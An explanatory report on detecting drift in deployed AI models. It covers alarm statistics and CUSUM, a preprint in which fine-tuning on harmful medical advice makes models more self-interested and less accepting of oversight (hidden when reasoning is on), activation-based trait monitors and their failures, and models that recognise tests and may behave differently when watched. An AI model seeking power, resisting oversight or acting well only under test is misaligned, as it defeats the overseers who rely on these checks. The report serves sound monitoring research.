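Separate limits help only if the fault affects some groups more than others. If Anthropic had divided requests by language, and the routing fault had affected 0.8% of requests in every language, each group's average would have fallen by the same 0.4 points as the overall average, and the smaller samples would have made the fall harder to detect. Grouping by server would have worked much better. In a sample of 20,000 requests, about 160 would have gone to the wrong servers, and a 50-point fall among them would have been unmistakable.

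### Partial pooling and small groups

Real groups are rarely equal in size. The standard deviation is 0.8 points for a group with 2,500 graded requests and 8 points for one with 25. If both have an alarm limit of 5 points, the smaller group will trigger a false alarm in roughly a quarter of checks, and the larger one almost never will.

Partial pooling reduces these false alarms by moving each group's measured change towards the average change for all groups. The weight on the group's own measurement is

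w = v² / (v² + s²)

where v is the standard deviation of the true changes between groups and s is the noise in that group's measurement. If true changes typically vary by 2 points, the larger group's weight is 0.86, so the monitor mostly believes its data. The smaller group's weight is only 0.06, so the monitor mostly assumes that it has changed by as much as everyone else.

Partial pooling makes sense when groups tend to change together, but it works badly when a fault affects one small group. Suppose the other groups have not changed. The larger group reaches the 5-point limit on the adjusted figure, and triggers an alarm, after a measured fall of 5.8 points. The smaller group would need a measured fall of 85 points, which is impossible because it started at 80%, so partial pooling has removed its real alarms along with its false ones.

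A company can avoid this by grading a larger share of requests from small groups. If the small group sends at least 400 requests a week and the company grades 400 instead of 25, the noise falls from 8 points to 2 and the weight rises to 0.5. A measured fall of 10 points would then trigger the alarm. For a group that sends only 25 requests a week, the company would have to combine 16 weeks of data to get the same result, and a sudden fault could cause harm for months before anyone noticed.

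## Harmful fine-tuning: a changed model that passes its behavioural test

Averaging over requests can hide damage to a few users, and averaging over traits can hide a change in one trait. A test can also miss a change if it runs the model with settings that keep the change from appearing in its answers. Kaplan shows both problems in his October 2026 preprint, for which he trained two language models on harmful medical advice.

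Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, and businesses use it to adapt models for work such as customer service. It can change how a model behaves on subjects the examples don't cover. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when the new behaviour is harmful. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, personal finance and car maintenance produced it. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and a company is less likely to notice subtle errors in its training data.

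### Known doses and matched questions

Kaplan used Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. He fine-tuned versions of each on 6,000 medical questions with answers. A chosen share of the answers, which he calls the dose, was subtly harmful, and the rest were correct. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so versions of the same model differed only in dose. Because the doses are known, they can be used to check a measure of drift.

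He then tested each version with three sets of questions about other subjects:

- *Self-interest:* 30 questions ask whether the model would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs.
- *Accepting oversight:* 30 questions ask whether it would let its operator stop or modify it.
- *Harmful requests:* 35 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, ask for help that the model should refuse.

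Each question about self-interest or oversight comes in six wordings. Kaplan calls the desired answer "aligned" and counts a hedged answer as not aligned. Drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

A larger language model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored the answers. An AI assistant also labelled a sample of 60 answers, and Kaplan labelled 20 of them. Llama's scores agreed with these labels on 96% of the sampled answers that took a clear position.

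The paired comparison sets each answer against the reference model's answer to the same wording. The six wordings of a question tend to get similar answers, so Kaplan treats the 30 questions, not the 180 wordings, as independent. Treating every answer as independent would have understated the variance of some comparisons by a factor of three.

Kaplan's reference is the version fine-tuned only on correct advice. This separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself, but it can make a fine-tuned model look safer than it is. With reasoning switched off, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 points lower after training on correct advice than before any fine-tuning. Drift measured from the correct-advice version doesn't include that drop. A company deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model therefore also needs to compare it with the original, and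 Kaplan recommends making both comparisons.

### What the null test measures

Every version answered all the questions twice. Nothing had changed between the two samples, so any difference was noise. Kaplan calls this comparison the null test. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, but the differences went in both directions and partly cancelled out, so the signed average was only 0.6 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

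Most of the noise came from the models' randomness. The scorer accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and when it rescored 600 answers, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. More questions would therefore improve precision much more than a better scorer would. Kaplan points out that a scorer's constant bias cancels when the same scorer judges both versions. The comparison fails only if the model changes in a way that the scorer can't recognise.

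The method comes from research on cheaper ways to run models. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) compared a model stored at 4-bit precision with the same model at 16 bits. He found no difference in quality, using a test that could detect differences as small as 0.3 points.

The null test leaves out variation between servers. This variation reached about 3 points for the unmodified Qwen, and Kaplan compared some of the fine-tuned versions across servers.

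### A 5-point tolerance that only one set of questions could enforce

The minimum detectable drift differed greatly between the three sets. The table gives Kaplan's figures for the 75% dose with Qwen's reasoning on. The last two columns are calculated from these figures using the usual formulas.

| Question set | Questions used | Minimum detectable drift | Chance of detecting a true 5-point fall | Questions needed to detect it 80% of the time |
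|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 30 | 3.2 points | 99% | about 12 |
| Accepting oversight | 30 | 5.7 points | 69% | about 39 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 35 | 14.7 points | 16% | about 300 |

With a 5-point tolerance, the company could rely on the self-interest questions, but it would miss a 5-point fall in acceptance of oversight nearly a third of the time and a 5-point fall in refusals five times out of six. Most companies would probably care most about refusals, which had the least precise test.

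An imprecise test can still give an informative result. The measured drift in oversight at the 75% dose was +0.3 points, with a 90% interval from −2.9 to +3.6. This rules out a 5-point fall with those settings, though nobody could have counted on that in advance.

Precision also depends on the model's starting rate of aligned answers. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, and a rate that close to 100% varies little. With reasoning off, the rate was about 85%, and the minimum detectable drift on self-interest for the 25% dose was 8.0 points. A 5-point tolerance would have needed about 77 questions in that case.

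### The same model with reasoning on and off

Kaplan asked the fine-tuned versions of Qwen the self-interest questions and 240 medical questions that he had kept out of the training data, first with reasoning on and then with it off.

| Harmful share of training answers | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
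|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist harmful training until the dose reached 90%, but with reasoning off it got steadily worse as the dose rose. Llama behaved more like Qwen without reasoning, drifting by −18.6 points at the 75% dose and −30.6 points at 100%.

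A 5-point limit therefore passes the 75% version with reasoning on and fails it with reasoning off. Both results are correct, because the percentage of aligned answers depends on the settings as well as the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The pass only covers use with reasoning on. Even an approval rule would have passed the model in that setting, because the 90% interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points. With reasoning off, even the favourable end of the 95% interval was a fall of 21 points.

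Companies change this setting to save time or money, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in March 2026. If a hospital approved the 75% version with reasoning on and later switched reasoning off, the share of harmful answers to medical questions would rise from 2% to 42% with no change to the model's weights. The true figures are probably higher, because the scorer recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful.

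A monitor also needs a separate reference score for each setting. Turning reasoning off lowered the correct-advice version's self-interest score from 96.6% to 87.8%. With a 5-point limit, comparing the lower score with a reference measured with reasoning on would raise an alarm, even though the model had learned nothing harmful.

The 25% dose shows a different weakness. With reasoning off, the measured drift on self-interest was −4.7 points, with a 90% interval from −9.2 to +0.3. An alarm limit of 5 points would raise no alert, but an approval rule would reject the model. The model also gave harmful answers to 8% of the medical questions, which a tolerance for self-interest does not cover.

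### How solid the two figures are

The −1.2 is less certain than its interval suggests, because Kaplan ran the 75% version and the reference on different servers. A 3-point difference between servers could have masked part of a real drop, so the true drift could be as large as about −6 points. That seems unlikely, because when Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on an early server and a later one, the later one gave lower scores, which would have exaggerated a drop.

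How he handled unfinished answers matters more. Qwen could use up to 8,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer together. If it reached the limit before answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again, up to three times. In a later experiment, on a single server, he instead stopped the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and made the model answer.

| Reasoning allowed | None | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
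|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest drift, 75% dose | −20.9 | −4.7 | −1.7 | −4.4 |
| Self-interest drift, 100% dose | −39.8 | −20.4 | −15.6 | −16.9 |

With 4,096 tokens, the 75% version drifted by 4.4 points, which is detectable but just within the 5-point limit. Kaplan suggests that the longest attempts account for more of the drift and that discarding them hid some of it, although the evidence for this is weak. Users would presumably see the bad attempts too.

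The drift of −30.4 points is also the largest of three measurements. The same version without reasoning drifted by −20.9 points in this experiment and −22.9 in another. All three are far beyond any limit discussed, but they differ from each other by more than one would expect from the null test, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

The unfinished answers are a warning sign that can be counted without a scorer. The unmodified Qwen almost never ran out of tokens, while the version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the questions and the 100% version on 40%. Counting unfinished answers shows that someone has altered the model, but hardly distinguishes good training data from bad.

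### Why reasoning keeps the drift out of the answers

Kaplan considers three explanations, which could all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Reasoning may also bring back the effects of the model's earlier safety training. Finally, reasoning pushes every version close to 100% aligned, which leaves little room for differences. This ceiling can't explain most of the effect, because a drop of 20 to 30 points would still be visible.

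To separate the first two explanations, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either dots or one repeated sentence. At the 75% dose, drift was about 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with either filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning. The content of the reasoning therefore matters. The filler may have helped too, but its effect was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons.

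He also checked whether the model reasoned its way to a harmful conclusion and then wrote a harmless answer. This happened in fewer than 2% of replies. The opposite was more common in the 100% version, where 22 of 335 replies had aligned reasoning followed by a misaligned answer. The scorer had been checked only on answers, so its labels for reasoning are less reliable.

Including reasoning in the harmful training examples would test the first explanation directly, but Kaplan has not done this. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which studies models that misbehave only in contexts resembling their training, provides some related evidence. In one experiment, the training examples came with an instruction that accounted for the bad behaviour. When a test repeated that instruction word for word, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time if it had been trained without written reasoning,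 and 3.1% of the time if the training examples included it. Reasoning in the training data can evidently change what a model learns, but this experiment did not switch reasoning on and off as Kaplan did.

### An overall score that did not move

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader test of seven traits on the unmodified Qwen and the 0% and 100% versions, with reasoning on. In the 100% version, the score across all seven traits fell by 2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4), so it showed no detectable drift, even though self-interest had fallen by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16.

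If all seven traits counted equally, those two falls alone would have lowered the overall score by almost 5 points, so the other traits must have offset about half of that, through real improvement or chance. Judging from the interval, only falls of about 7.5 points or more could be reliably detected in the overall score. A company with a 5-point limit on this score would have passed this model, which was trained entirely on harmful advice.

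The evidence for the falls in self-interest and acceptance of oversight is uneven. Kaplan chose these traits because they had changed most, which tends to exaggerate the change, so he wrote new questions for the main experiments. On those, self-interest fell by 12 points, which confirms the result. Acceptance of oversight fell by 17 points with reasoning off but by less than 3 with reasoning on, and Kaplan does not consider the smaller fall reliable. Separate limits for each trait would have caught the change in self-interest, though they usually produce more false alarms.

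### Reading the model's internal activity

Another way to look for drift is to measure activity inside the network. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to find a pattern in them for a trait such as sycophancy. Researchers record the activations when the model shows the trait and when it doesn't, then subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations. When Anthropic's researchers shifted the activations of two open models along such a direction, the models began to show the trait, so the link between the direction and the trait is more than a coincidence.

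Kaplan used a version of this method from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They find directions for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each trait, they give the original model five instructions that express it and five that contradict it, each with the same 30 questions. The difference between the two average activations, scaled to length 1, is the trait direction d. They later run 115 neutral prompts through the fine-tuned model and calculate

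Δs = (h₁ − h₀) · d

where h₀ and h₁ are the average activations before and after fine-tuning. Δs is how far the model has moved in the direction of the trait. The measurement takes place before the model writes anything, so reasoning can't affect it.

In Kaplan's experiment, the power-seeking reading rose with the dose in much the same way as self-interested answers did when reasoning was off. Both columns show drift as a share of the drift at the 100% dose.

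| Harmful share of training answers | Power-seeking reading | Self-interest drift, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 49% | 35% |
| 75% | 71% | 71% |
| 90% | 94% | 84% |

At the 75% dose, the model's internal activity had made most of the full shift, while its answers with reasoning on had barely changed. But two versions trained on the same data with different random starting points differed by 16% of the full shift in power-seeking, so the 20% reading at the 25% dose is only slightly above the variation between training runs.

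The readings also distinguish poorly between harmful and harmless changes. Training on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading, and the harmful content then shifted it further by about half that amount. If the unmodified model were the reference, any limit tight enough to catch the harmful shift would also flag the model trained on correct advice. Kaplan could isolate the harmful shift only because he had a matched model trained on good data, which a company with one questionable dataset may not have.

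Nghiem and colleagues had more success by looking at all seven traits together. They trained a monitor, a separate statistical model that used the pattern of movements to predict what share of a language model's answers would be misaligned. They tested it on 468 snapshots taken while four small models learned from three datasets the monitor had not seen. It flagged 213 of the 217 snapshots with more than 6% misaligned answers and raised false alarms on 5 of the 251 others. A separate experiment used matched harmful and harmless advice on extreme sports. Training on the harmless advice moved two of the models about two-thirds to three-quarters as far as training on the harmful advice did, but the monitor's false-alarm rate was under 1%.

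The 6% limit came partly from a check of how well the monitor worked on its own calibration data, so it doesn't show how much misalignment is acceptable. The monitor gave little advance warning. Across 24 harmful training runs, it raised the alarm before the answers crossed the limit in four runs, at the same snapshot in 16, and later in four. Its main advantage is that each check takes little compute, so a developer can reserve the more compute-intensive behavioural test for models that it flags.

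The monitor needs recalibrating for new models. On a larger version of Qwen, it missed every dangerous snapshot before Nghiem and colleagues recalibrated it, and 16% afterwards. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration did not fix that.

All these methods need the model's activations, and the seven-trait monitor also needs snapshots from training. A developer has both, and anyone can get activations from a model with public weights. A hospital that uses a closed model through an API can get neither. If the API lets the hospital turn reasoning off, testing the model without reasoning may be the closest substitute.

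### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could pass any behavioural check. Two language models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7, on average, for how much they looked like a test. Among the 30 self-interest questions, those that looked most like a test showed no more or less drift than the others. This is only mildly reassuring. If nearly all the questions look like tests, comparing them with one another can't show how the model would answer a real user. Kaplan had no questions from real users.

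Kaplan also counted how often Qwen mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. The unmodified model and the versions trained on medical advice did so on 11% to 15% of questions. The figure rose to 75% when he put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the unmodified model's conversation before each question. The model's answers did not drift in that condition, and Kaplan takes this as a sign that recognising a test did not shape his results. But we would also expect no drift if the model behaved well because it had recognised a test. He acknowledges that he cannot rule this out, and he did not test a model that hides drift on purpose.

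Frontier models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the models ranked the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best. Li and colleagues did not examine whether models act on this ability unprompted.

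The evidence on that question is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which altering a model's awareness of a test changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about a test had little or no effect on their answers. The problem already has practical consequences. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

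### How far the results reach

Kaplan, the preprint's only author, decided which answers counted as aligned and reviewed every question about self-interest and oversight himself. He tested two small open models and caused the drift deliberately, so the results don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning or a supplier's update causes it. For most doses, he did only one training run. It is unknown whether reasoning hides drift as well in large models.

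The main experiments also used only chat questions, many of which ask what the model *would* do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such tests may be a poor way to judge systems in real use. Kaplan himself cites a study in which safety training made a model look aligned in chat while it still misbehaved as an agent.

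The 5-point limit is not based on harm. Kaplan had treated 5 points as "no effect" when he planned the experiments, but he did not formally set it as the limit before taking the measurements. With a 2.5-point tolerance, the 75% version would have failed the approval rule even with reasoning on.

The preprint is recent, and nobody appears to have published a reply or replication yet. Kaplan has released his code and the score of every answer, so other researchers can check the analysis or repeat the experiments on larger models.

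## Gradual drift: changes too slow for the alarm

Kaplan compared every fine-tuned model with the same saved reference, but monitors of live systems often compare the latest measurements with other recent ones. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* notes that most detection methods use such sliding windows. With a sliding window, a slow decline can continue for years without an alarm because the reference declines too.

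### Fixed and moving references

Suppose the chat assistant's refusal rate starts at 95% and falls by 0.4 points a week, and the alarm limit is 2 points. Each week, the monitor compares the new rate with the mean of the previous four weeks. Those four weeks are on average two and a half weeks old, so the deviation stays at 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 point for as long as the decline continues. After a year, the refusal rate has fallen by almost 21 points, to about 74%. A monitor that compared each week with the original 95% would have measured a drop of 2.4 points in the sixth week and raised an alarm.

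In general, if the reference is the mean of the previous w weeks and the score falls by r points a week, the deviation settles at

r × (w + 1) / 2

With four weeks and a 2-point limit, any steady decline slower than 0.8 points a week stays inside the limit, even though it could add up to over 40 points in a year. Noise makes only a little difference. If each weekly score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, chance would push the deviation in the example over the limit about twice a year, but the next week's figure would usually be back to normal.

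A third option is a growing reference, which starts at a fixed point and adds each new week's data. The figures in this table are for a decline that begins when monitoring does, without noise.

| Reference | Deviation in week 6 | Deviation in week 52 | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the original score | 2.4 points | 20.8 points | week 6 |
| Mean of all earlier weeks | 1.4 points | 10.6 points | week 10 |
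| Mean of the previous four weeks | 1.0 point | 1.0 point | never |

The argument for a moving reference is that a fixed one becomes outdated. If a company launches a homework assistant in August, its users and their questions will change when school starts, and a reference from August will produce alarms all autumn although nothing is wrong. Drift can also be cyclical, which *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines as the same distributions recurring in a fixed order, like the seasons. For such data, the company can compare each September with the previous one. A steady decline would still show up, because it would have accumulated for a year, but this comparison is impossible in the first year.

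A company should keep both kinds of reference, because a moving reference is good at finding sudden changes, while a fixed one measures the total loss since somebody last judged the model acceptable. The tolerance should apply to that total. The fixed reference works best with a fixed set of test prompts, like the company's refusal test. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which tests for drift in e-commerce data, uses a moving reference for one dataset and a fixed one for another, and reports that the fixed one needs much less computation.

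The company will sometimes have to replace the fixed reference, for instance after it deliberately changes what the assistant should refuse. Replacing it on a schedule would let slow drift go unnoticed again. A drop of 0.15 points a week adds up to 1.95 points in a quarter, so a company that replaced its reference every quarter could lose almost 8 points a year without exceeding its 2-point limit. It should replace the reference only after an approval test shows that the new level is acceptable.

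### Adding up small deviations

A simple alarm limit considers each week separately. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, also uses the weeks before. It keeps a running total, S:

S = max(0, previous S + deviation − allowance)

The deviation is how far the score has dropped below the fixed reference, and the allowance is an amount the test subtracts each time. When nothing has changed, the deviations scatter around zero, and the allowance keeps returning S to zero. When the score stays low, the excess over the allowance accumulates until S passes the alarm limit.

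For the refusal test, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, common settings give an allowance of 0.25 points and a limit of 2.5 points. A run might look like this:

| Week | True drop | Measured drop | Measured drop minus allowance | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.65 | 3.15 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in week 4, before any measured drop has reached 2 points. But a simple limit of 1.5 points, which would produce roughly as few false alarms, would also have fired in week 4, because a decline of 0.4 points a week soon becomes large enough for either method to detect.

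CUSUM helps much more with small changes that persist. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives the average number of checks before an alarm for CUSUM with these settings and for a simple limit of three standard deviations:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Simple limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
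| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

If the refusal rate dropped by half a point (one standard deviation) and stayed there, the simple limit would take 44 weeks to detect the change and CUSUM about 10. The simple limit is slightly faster for large shifts, and according to the chapter, factories often run both.

CUSUM can detect gradual drift even with a moving reference. In the opening example, the constant deviation of 1 point adds 0.75 to S every week, so the alarm would come in week 5 instead of never. Only declines slower than 0.1 points a week would still go undetected, though these could add up to 5 points a year.

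A company that has a 2-point tolerance and doesn't want an alarm about a lasting half-point drop can set the allowance at 2 points. S then tends to grow only when the true drop exceeds the tolerance. In the example, the alarm would come in week 9, after a loss of 3.6 points.

The allowance and the limit also determine the detection delay. *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues), a paper led by FDA researchers, simulates a performance score that falls suddenly from 0.86 to 0.83, with a daily standard deviation of 0.05. It gives both the allowance and the limit as multiples of that standard deviation.

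| Allowance | Limit | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 27 days | 404 days |
| 0.6 | 5 | 37 days | 1,251 days |
| 1 | 4 | 184 days | 8,197 days |
| 1 | 5 | 424 days | 62,519 days |

These delays are longer than necessary. The usual advice is to set the allowance at half the shift to be detected, which is 0.3 here. An allowance of 0.6 cancels the whole drop, so S passes the limit only through random variation. With an allowance of 1, S tends to fall even after the change.

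Results are better for larger shifts. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM* (2026), by most of the same researchers, reports an average delay of at most 5 days for a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, with 293 days between false alarms. The researchers monitored the share of mammograms that a cancer detector classified as negative, a measure that needs no confirmed diagnoses. But both papers tested only sudden changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes CUSUM as well suited to small, gradual shifts, but the delays measured for sudden changes don't show how long it would take to detect one in a hospital.

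CUSUM also relies on a known normal average and stable noise around it. Prathapan and colleagues list the need for a healthy starting period as a limitation. If the reference is wrong by half a standard deviation, an unchanged model looks as if it had shifted by that much, and false alarms come every 38 checks instead of every 465, according to the textbook's table. A reference based on only four weeks of data would be wrong by at least that much about a third of the time.

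### Simulated robots with drifting sensors

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) tested gradual drift in four standard simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. Each robot had a control policy, which chose its movements, and a "world model", a small neural network that predicted the next sensor readings. The prediction error was the squared distance between the predicted and actual readings, and a large error could mean a faulty sensor.

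Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps. The first 300 steps provided the fixed reference, and then Hong added a growing offset to the velocity readings. The offset after t steps was ε × t, where ε ranged from 0.0001 to 0.5. Hong used three families of detector:

- One smoothed the prediction error and checked whether it stayed several standard deviations above normal.
- Another checked whether the error had become more variable within a 50-step window.
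- The last compared the error with the highest 5% or 1% of values from the reference period.

Hong reports that every robot had a sharp boundary in drift rate, below which the detectors almost never fired and above which they almost always did. The table gives the range of this boundary across different settings of the first detector.

| Robot | Normal prediction error | Boundary drift rate (ε) |
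|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 |

A low noise floor did not guarantee sensitivity to drift. Hopper had the most accurate world model but also the highest boundary, because the boundary also depends on how strongly the prediction error responds to drift. Larger world models predicted better, but the boundary stayed almost unchanged.

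The pattern has exceptions. In Walker2d, the detectors fired in 12% to 44% of runs with practically no drift, so the detection rate there can't have started near zero.

Hong describes drift below the boundary as absorbed into normal variation, but the runs may simply have been too short to detect it. The offset keeps growing while the reference stays fixed. At a rate of 0.0003 per step, it reaches 0.21 after 700 steps and would reach 2.1 after 7,000. If detection depends mainly on the size of the offset, the boundary would be about ten times lower in runs ten times as long. Drift below the current boundary would then be detected late, which is a smaller problem than missing it entirely.

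Hong also tried CUSUM, which gave false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift. Hong concludes that CUSUM is fundamentally unsuited to this signal because the noise is unstable, meaning the world model makes larger errors at some times than at others. Unstable noise does violate CUSUM's assumptions, but Hong doesn't report the allowance or limit used. With the textbook's settings, CUSUM averages one false alarm every 465 checks even when the noise is perfectly stable, so about 78% of 700-step runs would have at least one. A higher limit might have removed many of the false alarms, but it would also have taken longer to detect drift.

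### Is oscillating drift invisible?

In a second experiment, the offset swung back and forth every 100 steps instead of growing. No detector found it in any robot, even at the largest ε. Hong concludes that monitors based on prediction error fundamentally cannot detect such drift.

Part of the difference comes from the size of the drift. The oscillating offset never exceeds ε, while the growing one reaches 700 times ε by the end of a run. Hong compares the two at ε = 0.01 in HalfCheetah, where the growing drift raised the power of the error signal to about 200 times normal and the oscillation left it near normal.

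Size can't fully explain why the oscillation went undetected, because at ε = 0.5 it was larger than some growing offsets that the most sensitive detectors found. Hong's explanation is that positive and negative deviations cancel out over each cycle, but squared errors can't cancel because they are never negative. Hong also suggests that the world model learned to treat the oscillation as normal, although it was trained before the drift began. A simpler possibility, which the experiment doesn't test, is that the model carries the offset in its input over to its prediction. The offset changes by at most about 6% of its maximum from one step to the next, so the prediction would remain nearly right.

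The result therefore applies only to these detectors, one cycle length and this way of measuring error, and oscillation may be detectable in other setups. Suppose an assistant's daily score has a standard deviation of 1 point and then starts to swing 5 points above and below its average over each week. The weekly average stays the same, so a weekly monitor would miss the change. But the variance of the daily scores rises from 1 to about 13.5, which a daily monitor would easily detect. The monitor has to measure more often than the cycle repeats and track variation as well as the average.

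### Harm before the alarm

Hopper, a one-legged robot that falls easily, shows the danger of a long detection delay. At ε = 0.05, it fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector fired. According to Hong, the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Part of that delay is a design choice, since one family of detectors uses a 50-step window. Hopper also fell in about half of the runs with almost no drift, so the drift made an already unstable robot less stable.

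In Hopper, a drift of 0.05 ended the run before the detectors had enough data, although it should have been easier to detect than a drift just above the boundary of about 0.01. The faster drift would therefore look harmless in a record of alarms.

Hong recommends external monitoring for fragile systems. This helps only if the external monitor gets its information sooner, for example from a second sensor that can be compared with the first at every step. Otherwise the system needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on detecting drift, such as a cap on its speed.

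A slower system can also do a lot of harm before an alarm. If the chat assistant receives 100,000 of the relevant requests a month and its refusal rate falls by 0.4 points a week, the additional harmful answers add up as follows:

| Monitor | Alarm | Additional harmful answers by then |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, as in the example | week 4 | about 900 |
| Fixed reference, 2-point limit | week 6 | about 1,900 |
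| Previous four weeks, 2-point limit | never | about 127,000 in the first year |

These figures assume the company learns each week's refusal rate immediately. When outcomes arrive late, as with missed cancers, the harm continues until the data come in.

### When the reference period is already in decline

A fixed reference works only if the model was healthy when staff recorded it. Suppose the company uses the assistant's first eight weeks as its reference, and the rate is already falling by 0.4 points a week. Their average is 1.8 points below the original score, so the monitor never counts that loss. The decline also makes the scores look noisier than they are, so a limit of three standard deviations would be more than 3 points instead of 1.5. The alarm would come in week 13, after a loss of about 5 points, instead of in week 4.

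*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports a much faster version of this problem. Three language models each had 30 conversations of 100 turns. At each turn, the user reported events such as deliveries to a warehouse and asked a question with an exact answer. Depending on the condition, the model saw either the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers, or only the new message and a correct summary of the situation so far.

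| Model | Whole conversation, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Correct summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

The collapse also happened in conversations where the questions stayed easy, so harder questions can't explain it. The two conditions differ in several ways, including text length, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the history caused the collapse.

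The decline began in the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a reference. One of Şenol's later tests, a CUSUM, used turns 1 to 30. GPT-4o-mini, given the whole conversation, averaged about 26% accuracy over those turns. Compared with that average, its later fall to 9% would look like a loss of 17 points, although it had lost 52 points since the first five turns.

Şenol wanted to calibrate each alarm limit so that at most 5% of unchanged conversations would trigger it. But accuracy also collapsed in the conversations meant to show normal behaviour, so in most configurations no limit met the target.

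Signals that a company can measure without knowing the right answers were little help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, while the similarity between its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

A separate experiment used 48 short maths problems, with the information spread over four to nine messages. Showing GPT-4o-mini its own earlier replies lowered its success rate from 90% to 69%. Şenol then arranged completed sessions in sequence to imitate a service that switches from hiding earlier replies to showing them. The best calibrated detector found the switch in only 6.7% of these sequences, barely above the 5% limit on false alarms set in calibration.

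The CUSUM on accuracy worked much better with a clean reference. With the correct summaries, which prevented the early collapse, it found 13 to 15 of the 18 deliberate changes in difficulty for each model. It still wasn't reliable, because it raised false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged Llama conversations. It also needs the correct answers.

Combining conversations would also help. By Şenol's formula, a check of 20 turns from one conversation can reliably detect a fall from 80% accuracy only if the fall is at least about 24 points. With 18 conversations, that minimum drops to about 5 points. A company could therefore compare turn 20 with turn 1 across many conversations, which would also make turn 1 a reference from before the decline.

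### Two baselines at a retailer

Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a monitor that the US retailer Target has run for over six months. Every four hours, a language model, OpenAI's o3, rates a sample of product recommendations from 1 to 10 for relevance. A rating of 3 or less counts as an alert. The monitor compares the average rating and the share of alerts with two baselines:

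| Check | Comparison | Warning | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Latest run with the past 7 days | Rating down 1.5 points or alerts up 15 points | Down 2.5 or up 25 |
| Gradual | Past 7 days with the past 30 days | Rating down 1 point or alerts up 10 points | Down 2 or up 20 |

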